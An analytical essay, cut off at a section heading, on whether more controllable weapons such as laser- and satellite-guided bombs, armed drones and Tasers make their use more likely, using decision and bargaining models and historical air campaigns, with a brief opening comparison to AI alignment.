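# Does making a weapon more controllable make its use more likely? The historical cases and the comparison with AI

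## What does it mean to control a weapon, and why might control lead to use?

A weapon is controllable to the extent that it does what its user intends, and only when its user intends it. Over the past century, engineers have made weapons more controllable by building bombs that steer towards a target, drones whose operators can watch a target before firing, nuclear warheads with smaller explosions, and coded locks for nuclear weapons. A recurring claim is that such improvements make weapons more likely to be used. A general who expects to hit only one building has fewer reasons to hold back than one who expects to destroy the whole street.

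Writers on AI risk have taken up the claim because aligning an AI system, which means making it try to do what its designers or users intend, also makes it more attractive to customers, investors and governments. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) compared alignment techniques with the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, and argued that nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

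### Three kinds of control

Control of effect is the ability to confine the harm to the chosen target, through accuracy or a smaller explosion. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, controlled when it exploded but not its effect. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that they expected a blast of 6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

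Reliability is the chance that a weapon works as designed when ordered to. A ballistic missile is reliable if it leaves its silo on command, flies its course and delivers a warhead that explodes. A missile that does this nineteen times in twenty can still carry a warhead far too large for its target.

Control of authorisation means ensuring that only the permitted person can activate the weapon. The standard example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon until a higher authority releases the code. The lock does not make the weapon more accurate, and it adds a part that could fail in a crisis.

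Nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation, but these two goals can conflict. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. In his account, looser control leads to use, which is an exception to any general claim that more control does. Predicting the effect of control therefore requires first specifying the kind of control.

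### Five meanings of "more use"

"More use" is as vague as "control". It can mean that leaders threaten to use a weapon more often, or that armed forces deploy it in more places or issue it to more people. It can mean that they fire it more often, or at a wider range of targets, including some they used to avoid, such as an arms store beside a school. It can also mean that people do more total harm with it.

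Threats, frequency of use, choice of targets and total harm can change independently. A report on American presidents carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that presidents issued nuclear threats but sought to avoid nuclear use, so the number of threats would be a poor measure of how close they came to using the weapons. But the political scientist Sagan (2000) argued that American nuclear threats meant to deter chemical and biological attacks cannot strengthen deterrence without also raising the chance that leaders will feel compelled to use nuclear weapons when they would otherwise choose not to. An air force may drop the same number of bombs each year but spread them over more targets. Total harm is the hardest to predict because it can fall even when threats, frequency of use and the number of targets all rise.

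### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a leader considers possible strikes one at a time, each with an expected benefit, b, and an expected cost, c. The cost includes the leader's own losses, the civilian deaths that the leader cares about or will have to answer for, and the risk that the weapon fails or the enemy escalates. The leader strikes when b is greater than c, so c is the threshold for use.

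Better control lowers c, and each kind lowers a different part of it. Accuracy reduces civilian deaths, and reliability reduces the chance of failure. Control of authorisation reduces the risk that a stolen weapon or an unapproved shot starts fighting nobody ordered. That risk comes mostly from having the weapon near the front, so locks should affect deployment more than how often a leader orders the weapon's use.

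In an invented example, a leader has 100 chances to strike over several years, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 100. With a crude weapon, c is 80, so the leader strikes on the 20 occasions where the benefit is above 80. A more controllable weapon lowers c to 60, so the leader strikes 40 times. Each strike with the crude weapon does 10 units of harm. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how much less harm each strike with the new weapon does.

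| | Expected cost (c) | Uses | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude weapon | 80 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Controllable weapon, large fall in harm | 60 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Controllable weapon, small fall in harm | 60 | 40 | 6 | 240 |

Total harm rises when the number of uses grows by a larger factor than harm per use shrinks, or N₁/N₀ > h₀/h₁, where N is the number of uses, h is the harm per use, and 0 and 1 mark before and after. In this example, uses doubled, so harm per use had to fall by half, to 5, for the leader's strikes to do no more damage than before.

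This result depends heavily on the even spread of benefits. Uses doubled because 20 occasions lay between the old threshold and the new one. If only 5 had lain there, uses would have risen from 20 to 25, and even the smaller improvement would have cut total harm, to 150. So the same weapon could raise total harm under one government and lower it under another, depending on how many strikes each considers almost worthwhile. That number is very hard to observe because governments seldom disclose the attacks they decided against.

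The costs a leader counts also differ from the harm a weapon does. A drone lowers c by sparing the life of a pilot, but this protects the user without giving more control over the weapon's effect. If c fell from 80 to 60 for that reason alone, harm per use would stay at 10 and total harm would double to 400. Schulzke and Walsh (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, ask whether reducing the cost of conflict encourages war, a broader question than whether control does. If a drone is both safer for its operator and more precise, a rise in strikes after its arrival would not by itself show which of these mattered.

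The leader estimates that the 20 extra strikes have an average benefit of 70, compared with 90 for the original 20. Each extra strike still looks worthwhile to the leader at the new, lower cost, but people who bear costs that the leader leaves out of c may well disagree.

### Substitution and added use

Of the 40 strikes with the controllable weapon, 20 are substitution, because the leader would otherwise have struck with the crude weapon. The other 20 are added use, because the leader would otherwise have used no weapon. If harm per use falls from 10 to 4, substitution reduces the harm on the first 20 occasions from 200 to 80, while added use raises the harm on the other 20 from zero to 80. People who defend precise weapons tend to talk about substitution, and critics about added use. They can both be right, in which case they disagree about how much of the use is of each kind.

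Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, apply similar reasoning to American police. An officer who wants to arrest someone can talk, use physical coercion, or draw a gun. These options differ in how long they take, the risk of injury to either party, and the risk of punishment for excessive force. A Taser, which disables a person with an electric shock, adds another option. Compared with a gun, it may make the suspect more likely to survive and the officer less likely to be punished. It may also be less likely than a struggle to leave the officer injured. The officer may therefore use the Taser in place of both harsher and milder force. If the shock is quicker than persuasion, the officer may also use force in situations that would otherwise have involved only talk, a worry known in the policing literature as "lazy cop syndrome".

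In the police case, the alternative to a middling weapon is sometimes a gentler method rather than a cruder weapon, which the phrase "a more controllable weapon" tends to hide. Ba and Grogger also point out that total injuries could rise even as injuries per incident fall, if the number of incidents grows enough, which is the same rule as in the invented example. On his website, Ba asks readers not to cite the short version of the study that appeared in 2019, so the study's reasoning and design are worth borrowing, but not its estimates for Chicago.

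### Risk compensation and the seat-belt dispute

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safeguard has made each one less dangerous. Using a weapon more because it is controllable would be an example. The best-measured case comes from road safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who wear seat belts feel safer and so drive less carefully. If he was right, belts should protect people inside cars but increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who are exposed to the less careful driving and have no belt to protect them. Researchers can test his argument by counting deaths in each group.

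Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, tested this with American data on belt use and traffic deaths. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by significantly less than the official road-safety agency assumed, and found no significant support for compensating behaviour. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended the data from 1997 to 2019. Under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5 to 9 per cent, with no clear change in deaths among people outside vehicles.

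The dispute is not quite settled. When Anderson and colleagues gave more populous states more weight, three of their four estimates linked a switch from a weaker law to a stronger one with more deaths outside vehicles, as Peltzman's theory predicts. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied Italy after it introduced penalty points on driving licences. Seat-belt offences fell by 68 per cent while other traffic offences barely changed, and the two economists report a strong compensating effect in injuries inside and outside cars. A single national reform allows fewer comparisons than dozens of American states that changed their laws in different years, so the American null result deserves more weight. On that evidence, compensation is either absent or too small to cancel the benefit of seat belts.

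Even partial compensation can undo much of the benefit of a less harmful weapon. In the invented example, a weapon with a harm of 4 per use would have cut total harm from 200 to 80 if the leader had kept striking 20 times. With the extra strikes, total harm still fell, but only to 160, so two thirds of the possible reduction was lost. Whether leaders compensate more than drivers do is an open question, but there is a reason to expect it. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt endangers themselves as well as others, while a leader who orders more strikes because each one does less harm mostly endangers other people.

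### Bargaining when war becomes cheaper

The decision model has a large gap because it leaves out the adversary's response. A state under threat can give way, and a state that expects its opponent to give way has no need to fire. Fearon (1995) built the standard model of this bargaining in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He starts by asking why rational leaders go to war when both sides always lose something by fighting. For any outcome of a war, there is a settlement that would divide the spoils the same way without those losses.

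In the model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p. War would cost A cA and B cB, measured on the same scale. If neither side seeks or avoids risk for its own sake, A expects p − cA from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − cB. Any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the sum of the two sides' war costs.

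Fearon illustrates this with two parties dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Suppose a new weapon cut the cost of war to $5 a side. Fighting would then be worth $45 to each, and the range of splits that both prefer to war would narrow from $40 (between $30 and $70) to $10 (between $45 and $55).

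A narrower range of acceptable settlements does not by itself cause a war. As long as fighting harms both sides, some settlement is better for both than war. Fearon shows this with a version of the model in which A makes a demand and B must either accept it or fight. If A knows how much harm a war would do to B and how likely each side is to win, A demands the most that B will concede, and B concedes it. A better weapon that raised A's chance of winning would make A's threats more effective and gain A more territory without being used.

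Now suppose B knows how much a war would cost it, but A is unsure. A larger demand gets A more if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own costs of fighting are not too large.

A's own costs affect how much it demands, and so the chance of war. Suppose again that $100 is at stake and the odds are even, but A knows only that war would cost B between $0 and $40, with every figure equally likely. (The set-up is Fearon's; the numbers are invented.) If war would cost A $20, A does best to demand $60. B will then fight if its own cost is below $10, which happens one time in four. If war would cost A only $5, A has less to lose if B refuses, so it does best to demand $67.50, and the chance of war rises to about 44 per cent.

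Even so, the effect depends on whose costs fall. Precise bombs that spare the enemy's cities also lower the enemy's costs. If a more precise weapon halves the costs on both sides, so that war costs A $10 and B anything up to $20, the chance of war in this example stays at one in four, because A's uncertainty about B's costs shrinks by the same proportion as A's own costs.

Hidden information can also lead to war by making the two sides disagree about who would win. In Fearon's extreme case, each side feels certain of victory and so values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. A lower cost of war makes this problem worse. When war costs each side $20, the two sides' estimates of their own chances must add up to more than 140 per cent to rule out a deal. When it costs each side $5, anything above 110 per cent is enough. Fearon's historical example is the war of 1904, when Russian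 leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. States cannot easily resolve such a disagreement by talking, because each has reason to exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or to hide its real capabilities so that the other cannot prepare for them. Two general staffs may disagree in this way about a new weapon whose accuracy is untested.

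Fearon treats each state as a single actor. He sets aside the case of a leader who enjoys the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he calls it very important in practice. His model therefore supports the limited claim that smaller losses from war leave less room for error and can make fighting more likely when states are uncertain about each other.

### What evidence would show causation

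A rise in the use of force after a new weapon arrives is weak evidence that the weapon caused it. Ba and Grogger report that the Washington State Patrol recorded 269 incidents of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, the year after. They do not conclude that Tasers caused the increase, since more crime or a more violent drug trade could have had the same result. The problem is worse for weapons of war, because new weapons often reach the front after a war has started, and because of it. A government that already means to strike more often also has good reason to buy accurate bombs. In that case, the intention to use the weapon causes the improvement in control, which is the reverse of the claim that control leads to use.

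Better evidence requires a comparison with people who did not get the new weapon or who already had it. In Chicago, sergeants had carried Tasers for years when the police department issued about 400 of them to patrol officers in March 2010. Ba and Grogger compared the change among patrol officers with the change among sergeants to separate the effect of the Tasers from anything that affected the whole force, such as a crime wave. Anderson and colleagues also checked earlier trends, and found that states that passed a strong seat belt law had followed the same path as other states before the law. In their main analysis, deaths inside vehicles dropped in the year the law took effect and stayed down. A military equivalent would compare two air forces, or two commands in one war, that had similar records until one received guided bombs.

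Researchers need to count all strikes, with any weapon. If they count only strikes with the new weapon, use will seem to rise sharply from zero even if the weapon only replaces older ones in strikes that would have happened anyway. To measure harm, they also need the deaths and damage from all strikes.

Where no comparison group exists, records of decisions can partly substitute for one. The strongest evidence would be a record of a leader rejecting a strike with the crude weapon and approving the same strike with the controllable one, for the stated reason that it would kill fewer bystanders or be less likely to fail. Records of leaders who had the controllable weapon and still declined to strike would be evidence against the claim that control leads to use, and historians need to look for those just as hard.

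Ba and Grogger describe an experiment in which Sousa and colleagues put 64 police officers through training scenarios and gave half of them Tasers in addition to their usual weapons. When the suspect was potentially lethal, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used a firearm, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers. The difference is statistically significant and suggests that officers used Tasers in place of firearms, though the group was small and the officers knew that nobody would die.

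## Did guided bombs and missiles make air strikes more frequent?

An ordinary bomb cannot correct its course once it leaves the aircraft. Its path depends on the bomb's shape, the wind, and the aircraft's speed and direction. A bomb released half a second late can land a hundred metres or more from its target. A precision-guided munition is a bomb, shell or missile that steers itself, or that someone steers, to its target, and it improves control of effect.

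The first widely successful guided bombs used a laser, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010). One aircraft held a laser beam on the target. The target scattered the light back up in a widening cone, and a second aircraft dropped a bomb into it. A seeker in the bomb's nose detected the light, and every few seconds the fins moved to bring the bomb back towards the centre of the cone. The guidance kit bolted onto an ordinary bomb and cost about $3,000 when the US Air Force tested it in combat in Vietnam in 1968.

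Cloud and smoke block lasers, so pilots in the 1991 Gulf War often abandoned laser-guided attacks and flew home with their bombs, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Before the war ended, the Air Force's leaders had decided to develop a weapon that worked in any weather. This became the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), another bolt-on kit, which uses satellite navigation signals to steer a bomb towards coordinates loaded before release. It is less accurate than a laser-guided bomb, but the crew does not need to see the target. In its first war, over Kosovo in 1999, 90 per cent of the JDAMs that B-2 bombers dropped landed within 10 metres of the target.

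### Fewer bombs for each target

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land. American bombers had an average CEP of about 370 metres in 1943, and it was still about 130 metres at the start of the Vietnam War. The better of the two laser-guided bombs in the 1968 trials averaged about 6 metres, and guided weapons in 1991 averaged about 3 metres.

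The difference was clear at Thanh Hoa, where a railway bridge carried supplies south through North Vietnam. By 1972, the United States had flown 871 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft without destroying it. On 13 May 1972, F-4 fighters attacked it with 26 laser-guided bombs and knocked the western span off its abutment. Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, gives 873 sorties and dates the guided attack to April, but agrees on the outcome.

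Guidance reduced the tonnage of bombs needed to bring down one span of a bridge far more than better aircraft did. According to Air Force figures in Mehuron's *Evolution of Precision Strike*, it took 240 tons in 1944 and 200 tons in 1965, after jets had replaced propeller bombers. In 1972 the same type of jet needed 12.5 tons of laser-guided bombs, and by 1991 the figure was 4 tons.

Murray (2007), in *The Moral and Ethical Implications of Precision-Guided Munitions*, cites an Air Force study of how many bombs it took to hit a target of about 18 by 30 metres with a 90 per cent chance of success. Crews needed 1,100 bombs in the Korean War and 176 in Vietnam. For a target of that size in the 1991 Gulf War, they needed about 30 unguided bombs or one laser-guided bomb. The single bomb was a best case, however. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found a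 hit rate of between 41 and 60 per cent for the F-117 stealth aircraft, which carried laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon and the main contractor had reported 80 per cent after the war.

### Fewer bombs in each war

The guided share of the munitions that American and allied aircraft used rose steeply after 1991, though not steadily.

| Air campaign | Guided share of munitions |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 8% |
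| Bosnia, 1995 | 69% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 35% |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

The figures for 1991, 1999 and 2003 come from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the one for Bosnia comes from Murray. The figure for Afghanistan comes from Amos Fox, a critic of precision warfare, whose figure for Kosovo is 29 per cent, lower than the magazine's.

The number of guided weapons used hardly changed between the two wars with Iraq, even though their share rose sharply. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) reports that American air forces used over 210,000 unguided munitions in 1991 and fewer than 10,000 in 2003. Together with the shares in the table, this implies roughly 18,000 guided weapons in the first war and at most about 21,000 in the second. The guided share rose because the use of unguided munitions fell so steeply. Most of this change was guided weapons replacing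 unguided ones, though the two wars also had different aims and targets.

Defenders of guided weapons can therefore point to a very large fall in the amount of explosive that air forces drop. According to an article on Just Security, a website about law and national security, accuracy lets air forces use smaller bombs as well as fewer of them. Crews once made up for poor aim with more and bigger bombs, and the ones that missed fell on people nearby. The laws of war also favour replacing unguided bombs with guided ones, because they require an attacker to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The article discusses whether an armed force that owns a more accurate weapon should have a legal duty to use it. But a government might avoid buying accurate weapons to escape such a duty.

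The effect on civilians is less clear. Murray cites estimates by human rights organisations of 2,300 civilian deaths in the 1991 war and about 500 in the 1999 Kosovo campaign, which used some 23,000 bombs. The total was much lower in Kosovo, but deaths per thousand munitions rose from about 10 to about 22, even though the guided share was four times as high. Much of the bombing in 1991 fell on troops in open desert, while in 1999 NATO attacked bridges, factories and offices in a populated country. If accuracy encourages air forces to strike closer to civilians, some of its benefit is lost, and comparing one guided bomb with one unguided bomb on the same target will not show that loss.

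### Targets that accuracy opened to attack

In 1972, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, precision let the US Air Force strike closer to civilian areas than before. It bombed the port at Haiphong without endangering foreign ships in the harbour, and North Vietnam's largest power plant without damaging the dam beside it. These cases come close to showing that precision led to additional strikes, because the danger to bystanders was a reason not to attack and more accurate bombs reduced that danger.

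Political limits on bombing had also encouraged the development of guided weapons. Washington did not let B-52s make full use of their ability to bomb whole areas of North Vietnam, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gradualism on Trial* lists this restriction as one of the reasons the Air Force sought greater precision. Political leaders had ruled out a kind of attack because it would do too much damage. After engineers found a way to do less damage, the Air Force could strike some of the targets.

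However, the United States resumed bombing North Vietnam in the spring of 1972 because the North Vietnamese army had invaded the South with tanks, not because guided bombs had become available. The laser-guided bomb had passed its combat trials between May and August 1968, but the White House stopped the bombing of the North before the Air Force could put the weapon into regular service. For the next four years, crews used it only in South Vietnam and Laos. The precision of guided bombs influenced what the Air Force attacked in the 1972 campaign, but most of the bombs it dropped were still unguided.

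In later wars, greater accuracy made it possible to attack more targets in cities. On the first night of the 1991 war, an F-117 hit a telephone exchange in the centre of Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb. Watts describes a similar change in artillery. In 1991 the US Army's main rocket launcher fired unguided rockets that each scattered more than 600 small grenades, so it was suited to open country. From September 2005 the Army fired a satellite-guided rocket in Iraq with a 200-pound warhead, small enough to use against single buildings in towns without much damage to nearby buildings. By March 2008 it had fired about 670 of them.

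Some supporters of precision weapons want the list of targets to grow further. An essay published by the Hoover Institution responds to the worry that accurate weapons make force too easy to use by arguing that the defenders of international order are too hesitant, so cheaper and more precise intervention would be welcome. It proposes reconsidering the immunity of civilian infrastructure and suggests that Western states might paralyse Iran's banking system and stock market. Such an attack might kill far fewer people than a battle, but that comparison holds only if the battle would otherwise have taken place. If a government would otherwise have done nothing, the attack is an additional use of force.

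### How estimates of civilian harm turn accuracy into permission

An officer who wants to bomb a building in a town usually needs approval, and in the American system the expected harm to civilians helps determine who must give it. A second Just Security article, by authors who had served in military operations, describes the procedure. Planners first work out how far from the explosion a weapon could injure people or damage buildings. If civilians or protected buildings are within that distance, they look for ways to reduce the danger. They can choose a guided bomb, set the bomb to explode inside the building so the walls absorb some of the blast, change the direction of the attack, or aim at a different part of the structure.

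If some danger remains, the planners estimate how many civilians the strike may injure or kill. The laws of war forbid the strike if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Otherwise, the estimate determines the rank of the person who may approve the strike. In the article's example, a strike that may kill two civilians might need approval from a one-star general instead of a lower-ranking team.

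A guided bomb can therefore make a strike permissible without any change in policy. Suppose the rules set the limit at two deaths and the estimate for an unguided bomb is six. A guided bomb with a delayed fuse might bring the estimate down to zero, and a junior team could then approve within minutes a strike that nobody could have approved before. This lowers the threshold for use, saves time, and spares the officer a request to a superior who may refuse.

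The same rules can also restrict the use of precise weapons. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, allowed air strikes on residential compounds only under very limited conditions, even though his forces had plenty of guided bombs. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed in counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. An approval limit is a political choice, and a commander who lowers it as fast as accuracy improves can keep the number of permitted strikes the same.

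Casualty estimates can also be wrong. Planners start with standard assumptions about how many people are usually in a type of building at a given hour, and replace these with current intelligence when they have it. In 1999 an American B-2 dropped five JDAMs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. All five landed where the crew had aimed them, but intelligence analysts had mistaken the embassy for a Serbian arms agency.

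### Accurate strikes that have to be repeated

Fox argues that precision leads to more strikes for another reason. In what he calls the precision paradox, a strike hits its target but fails to achieve its purpose, so commanders order more strikes or send in ground troops, and civilian deaths and damage accumulate. His first example is the American attempt to kill Iraq's leaders in March and April 2003. The strikes targeted 13 senior figures and killed none of them, while more than 100 bystanders died. Two JDAM guided bombs hit the house of Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", who was at home and survived.

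Fox's larger cases are the battles against Islamic State in Mosul, which lasted nearly ten months in 2016 and 2017, and in Raqqa, which lasted five. In his account, accurate strikes led to long wars of attrition instead of the short wars planners had hoped for. These wars used up guided bombs faster than factories could make them, so armed forces had to slow down or go back to unguided ones.

The paradox describes a real danger, and it is hard to dispute that accuracy is not the same as success. But Fox lacks the comparison he would need to support his stronger claim, that precision campaigns cause about as much destruction as unguided ones. He acknowledges that nobody can fight Mosul again with unguided bombs, and he calls the paradox a heuristic for that reason. Islamic State had fortified both cities and hid among their residents, which would have made the battles long and bloody with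 any weapon. The paradox also applies, by definition, only where the first strike fails, and a list of such cases cannot show how often that happens.

Two Balkan campaigns of the 1990s are counterexamples. Murray reports that in the 22-day Bosnian campaign of 1995, aircraft flew an average of only 1.5 attack sorties for each aim point they destroyed. In 1999, Serbia gave up Kosovo after 78 days of bombing, without a conventional ground war. Whether the bombing alone achieved this is open to argument, but Fox goes too far in writing that history offers no case in which precision strikes brought a war to a timely end.

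### Governments that aim at civilian life

Harm estimates and approval limits restrain only governments that want to spare civilians. In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler argue that restraint comes from political systems, not the weapon. They describe a Russian cruise missile that destroys a power substation in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv and leaves the surrounding apartment blocks standing, but without heat, light or water. In their view, the purpose of such a strike is to put pressure on the residents.

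Their most detailed case is Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. Over a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets, fishing boats and waterworks, and the targets of another 39 per cent could not be identified. Bales and Mutschler believe that the two governments would have considered unguided bombing of most of these targets a waste of military resources, and that precision made the attacks worthwhile. If so, precision led to more strikes for a reason that the usual argument leaves out. That argument holds that accuracy makes strikes more likely because it spares bystanders. In Yemen, accuracy reduced the number of bombs and flights needed to ruin a well, and the attackers counted civilian suffering as a benefit.

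The best support for their argument comes from cases where the air forces stayed the same and the politics around them changed. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi brought Saudi conduct under international scrutiny, attacks on civilians in Yemen declined, then rose again when United Nations monitoring weakened. Over Syria, Saudi and Emirati aircraft flew under American targeting rules and kept more closely to military targets than in Yemen. These comparisons are rough, since the enemy and the stage of the war also differed, but they suggest that the same air force can use accurate weapons in very different ways.

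Gaza is harder for Bales and Mutschler to explain, because Israel holds elections and has independent courts. They reply that Israel's checks on executive power have weakened, and that its idea of a military target has widened to include operatives' homes and high-rise buildings. They see a similar weakening in the United States. They may be right, but this makes their theory difficult to refute, because they can credit a democracy's institutions if it spares civilians and conclude that those institutions have eroded if it doesn't. The dispute is also mainly about who suffers from strikes, and Yemen is the only case where Bales and Mutschler give a reason to think that precision increased the number of strikes.

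### Precision, the end of the Cold War and command of the air

By 1991 the United States had owned laser-guided bombs for more than twenty years but had fought no large air campaign with them since Vietnam. It then fought in Iraq, Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq again within thirteen years. On timing alone, the collapse of the Soviet Union explains the change better than the invention of laser-guided bombs. The National Interest's *America's Ultimate Weapon of War* (2014) makes the same comparison and accepts that intervention would have become easier for the United States after the Cold War whatever weapons it had. But it also argues that few analysts would have expected simultaneous air campaigns in six countries, and that precision had a significant effect of its own.

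The timing doesn't clearly separate the effect of guided weapons from that of the Soviet Union's collapse, because guided bombs became common in the Air Force in the same decade. Murray notes that at the start of the 1991 war only three types of American aircraft could both drop and guide laser-guided bombs. By 1995 several more could, and by 2001 almost all combat aircraft could carry the JDAM.

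A third change was that American pilots seldom faced an opponent who could stop them. Curran (2019), in *Towards a genealogy of precision in discourse on drone warfare*, relays the argument that the United States has tried to avoid killing civilians since Vietnam more because technological superiority gave it the upper hand than out of greater virtue. Control of the air lets a pilot wait for a clear view or come back the next day, and it makes bombing safer for the attacker however accurate the bombs are.

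Comparing countries would help to separate these explanations, but Watts found that two decades after the Cold War the American military still had a virtual monopoly on long-range precision strike. The United States also had the strongest air force and was the country that the Soviet collapse had freed to act, so the obvious comparison, with countries that had fewer guided weapons, would not isolate the effect of the weapons.

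The American cruise-missile strikes of the 1990s raise a similar difficulty. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead to its target, and the early ones navigated by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The United States used 333 of them in the 1991 war, at over $1 million each. President Clinton later used them to punish attacks and plots outside any wider war. He struck Iraq's intelligence headquarters in June 1993, after a plot to kill former president Bush, and camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan in August 1998, after the bombing of two American embassies. These strikes look like added use, but they can't be attributed to accuracy alone, because the missiles also put no pilot at risk. Some of them may also have replaced piloted raids like the one in 1986, when President Reagan sent crews with laser-guided bombs to attack Libya in response to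 a terrorist bombing.

Kosovo is the best case for precision as a cause of air strikes. NATO governments had ruled out a ground war, and several were uneasy even about the number of civilian deaths that did occur. The National Interest considers it unlikely that NATO would have intervened without weapons that could hit Serbian targets and spare most civilians. No record of a rejected plan supports this judgement, but the pattern of the bombing fits it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the allies used guided weapons almost exclusively in the early weeks, when support was most fragile, and that large bombers later dropped large numbers of unguided bombs. Guided weapons may therefore have made the campaign easier to begin.

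After that war, the retired Marine general Bernard Trainor warned that air power might become so attractive to future leaders that it would "make force the first option rather than the last". Murray, an Air Force officer, extends this warning, arguing that the old principle was that war is bad and leaders should avoid it. If precision prevents most deaths, leaders may come to believe that only casualties are bad, and a war with few casualties would then need little justification.

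Murray also describes an opposing pressure, in which people become less tolerant of civilian deaths as weapons improve. People once accepted a stray bomb as part of war, but a guided missile that destroys a house full of refugees looks deliberate. In the simple decision model, accuracy lowers the number of deaths a leader expects but raises the political damage from each one. If a guided bomb cuts the expected deaths from 10 to 2, and each death does three times as much political damage, the total expected damage from those deaths falls by 40 per cent instead of 80. The threshold for use still drops in this example, but by much less than the improvement in accuracy suggests.

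Precision probably explains much of the decision to fight over Kosovo and much of the spread of targets into cities. It explains little of the decisions to go to war in 1991, 2001 or 2003. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the September 2001 attacks and the Bush administration's aims in Iraq were sufficient reasons, and a president with only unguided bombs would very likely still have gone to war. Precision mattered most to the decision when the attacker had least at stake, because the expected deaths of bystanders could then determine whether it went to war.

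In June 2025 American B-2 bombers attacked Iran's underground uranium-enrichment plant at Fordow with guided bombs of over 13 tonnes, designed to break through rock and concrete. As at Thanh Hoa, a guided weapon made it possible to attack a target that ordinary bombs could not destroy. But the Air Force had owned that bomb for more than a decade. The United States used it at Fordow after Israel had gone to war with Iran and spent nine days attacking its air defences and nuclear sites.

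## Did armed drones make leaders and the public readier to use force?

An armed drone is an aircraft with nobody on board that carries guided missiles. Its pilot watches the target on a screen, often from thousands of miles away. Many critics believe that drones make leaders too willing to use force. If they do, greater control may not be the only reason, because drones also remove the risk to the pilot.

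Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, call the two changes selectivity and pilot invulnerability. Selectivity means being able to identify and hit a chosen target with little harm to people nearby, so it is a form of control of effect. Pilot invulnerability means that the enemy cannot kill the person flying the aircraft. Militaries using older weapons had to choose between them, because a jet that flies low can aim better but is easier to shoot down. A drone crew can wait hours for bystanders to leave before firing a missile that lands within seconds, whereas a cruise missile may take minutes to arrive, which is long enough for a civilian to enter the target area.

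Comparing a drone with a crewed aircraft that carries similar missiles is the most useful way to tell whether lower risk to pilots or greater accuracy led to a rise in strikes. The two aircraft are about equally accurate, but the drone puts no pilot at risk.

### American strikes outside declared battlefields

In 2002 President George W. Bush authorised the first known use of an armed drone to kill an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, according to *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*. By 2018 the United States had launched hundreds of drone strikes on militant groups. Walsh and Schulzke report that most were in Pakistan's tribal areas, near the Afghan border, and others were in Yemen, Somalia, Iraq and Syria.

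The steepest rise in drone strikes came well after armed drones were introduced. Until early 2008, the United States launched strikes only when it believed it had reliable intelligence on the identity and location of a prominent terrorist. Bush then increased the pace and allowed "signature strikes" on people who behaved like militants, such as armed men travelling in a convoy, even if nobody knew who they were. Barack Obama had promised to bring American troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, but the number of drone strikes grew dramatically in his first term.

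The looser rules explain this timing better than the technology, which had already been in use for about six years. The technology may still have made the rules acceptable. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps argue that such killings had always been an option for military planners, but that planners had never been able to carry them out so easily. Congress raised little objection under either president. The main resistance came from the public, and the outcry over strikes in Pakistan encouraged Obama to adopt the "near certainty" rule on civilian deaths.

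*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* cites an estimate that most drone strikes support ground troops in combat, where a crewed aircraft could often have done the same job. In these cases, drones probably replaced crewed aircraft rather than adding strikes. They are more likely to have added strikes in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States had no large ground force to support, so the strikes there are a poor guide to drone use as a whole.

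Walsh and Schulzke note that critics blame drones for as many as 800 civilian casualties in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, though some estimates are much higher. They compare this with the American military's estimate that about 66,000 civilians were killed in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. The comparison favours drones only if the alternative to using them was an invasion rather than restraint.

### Does the public care about precision or the pilot?

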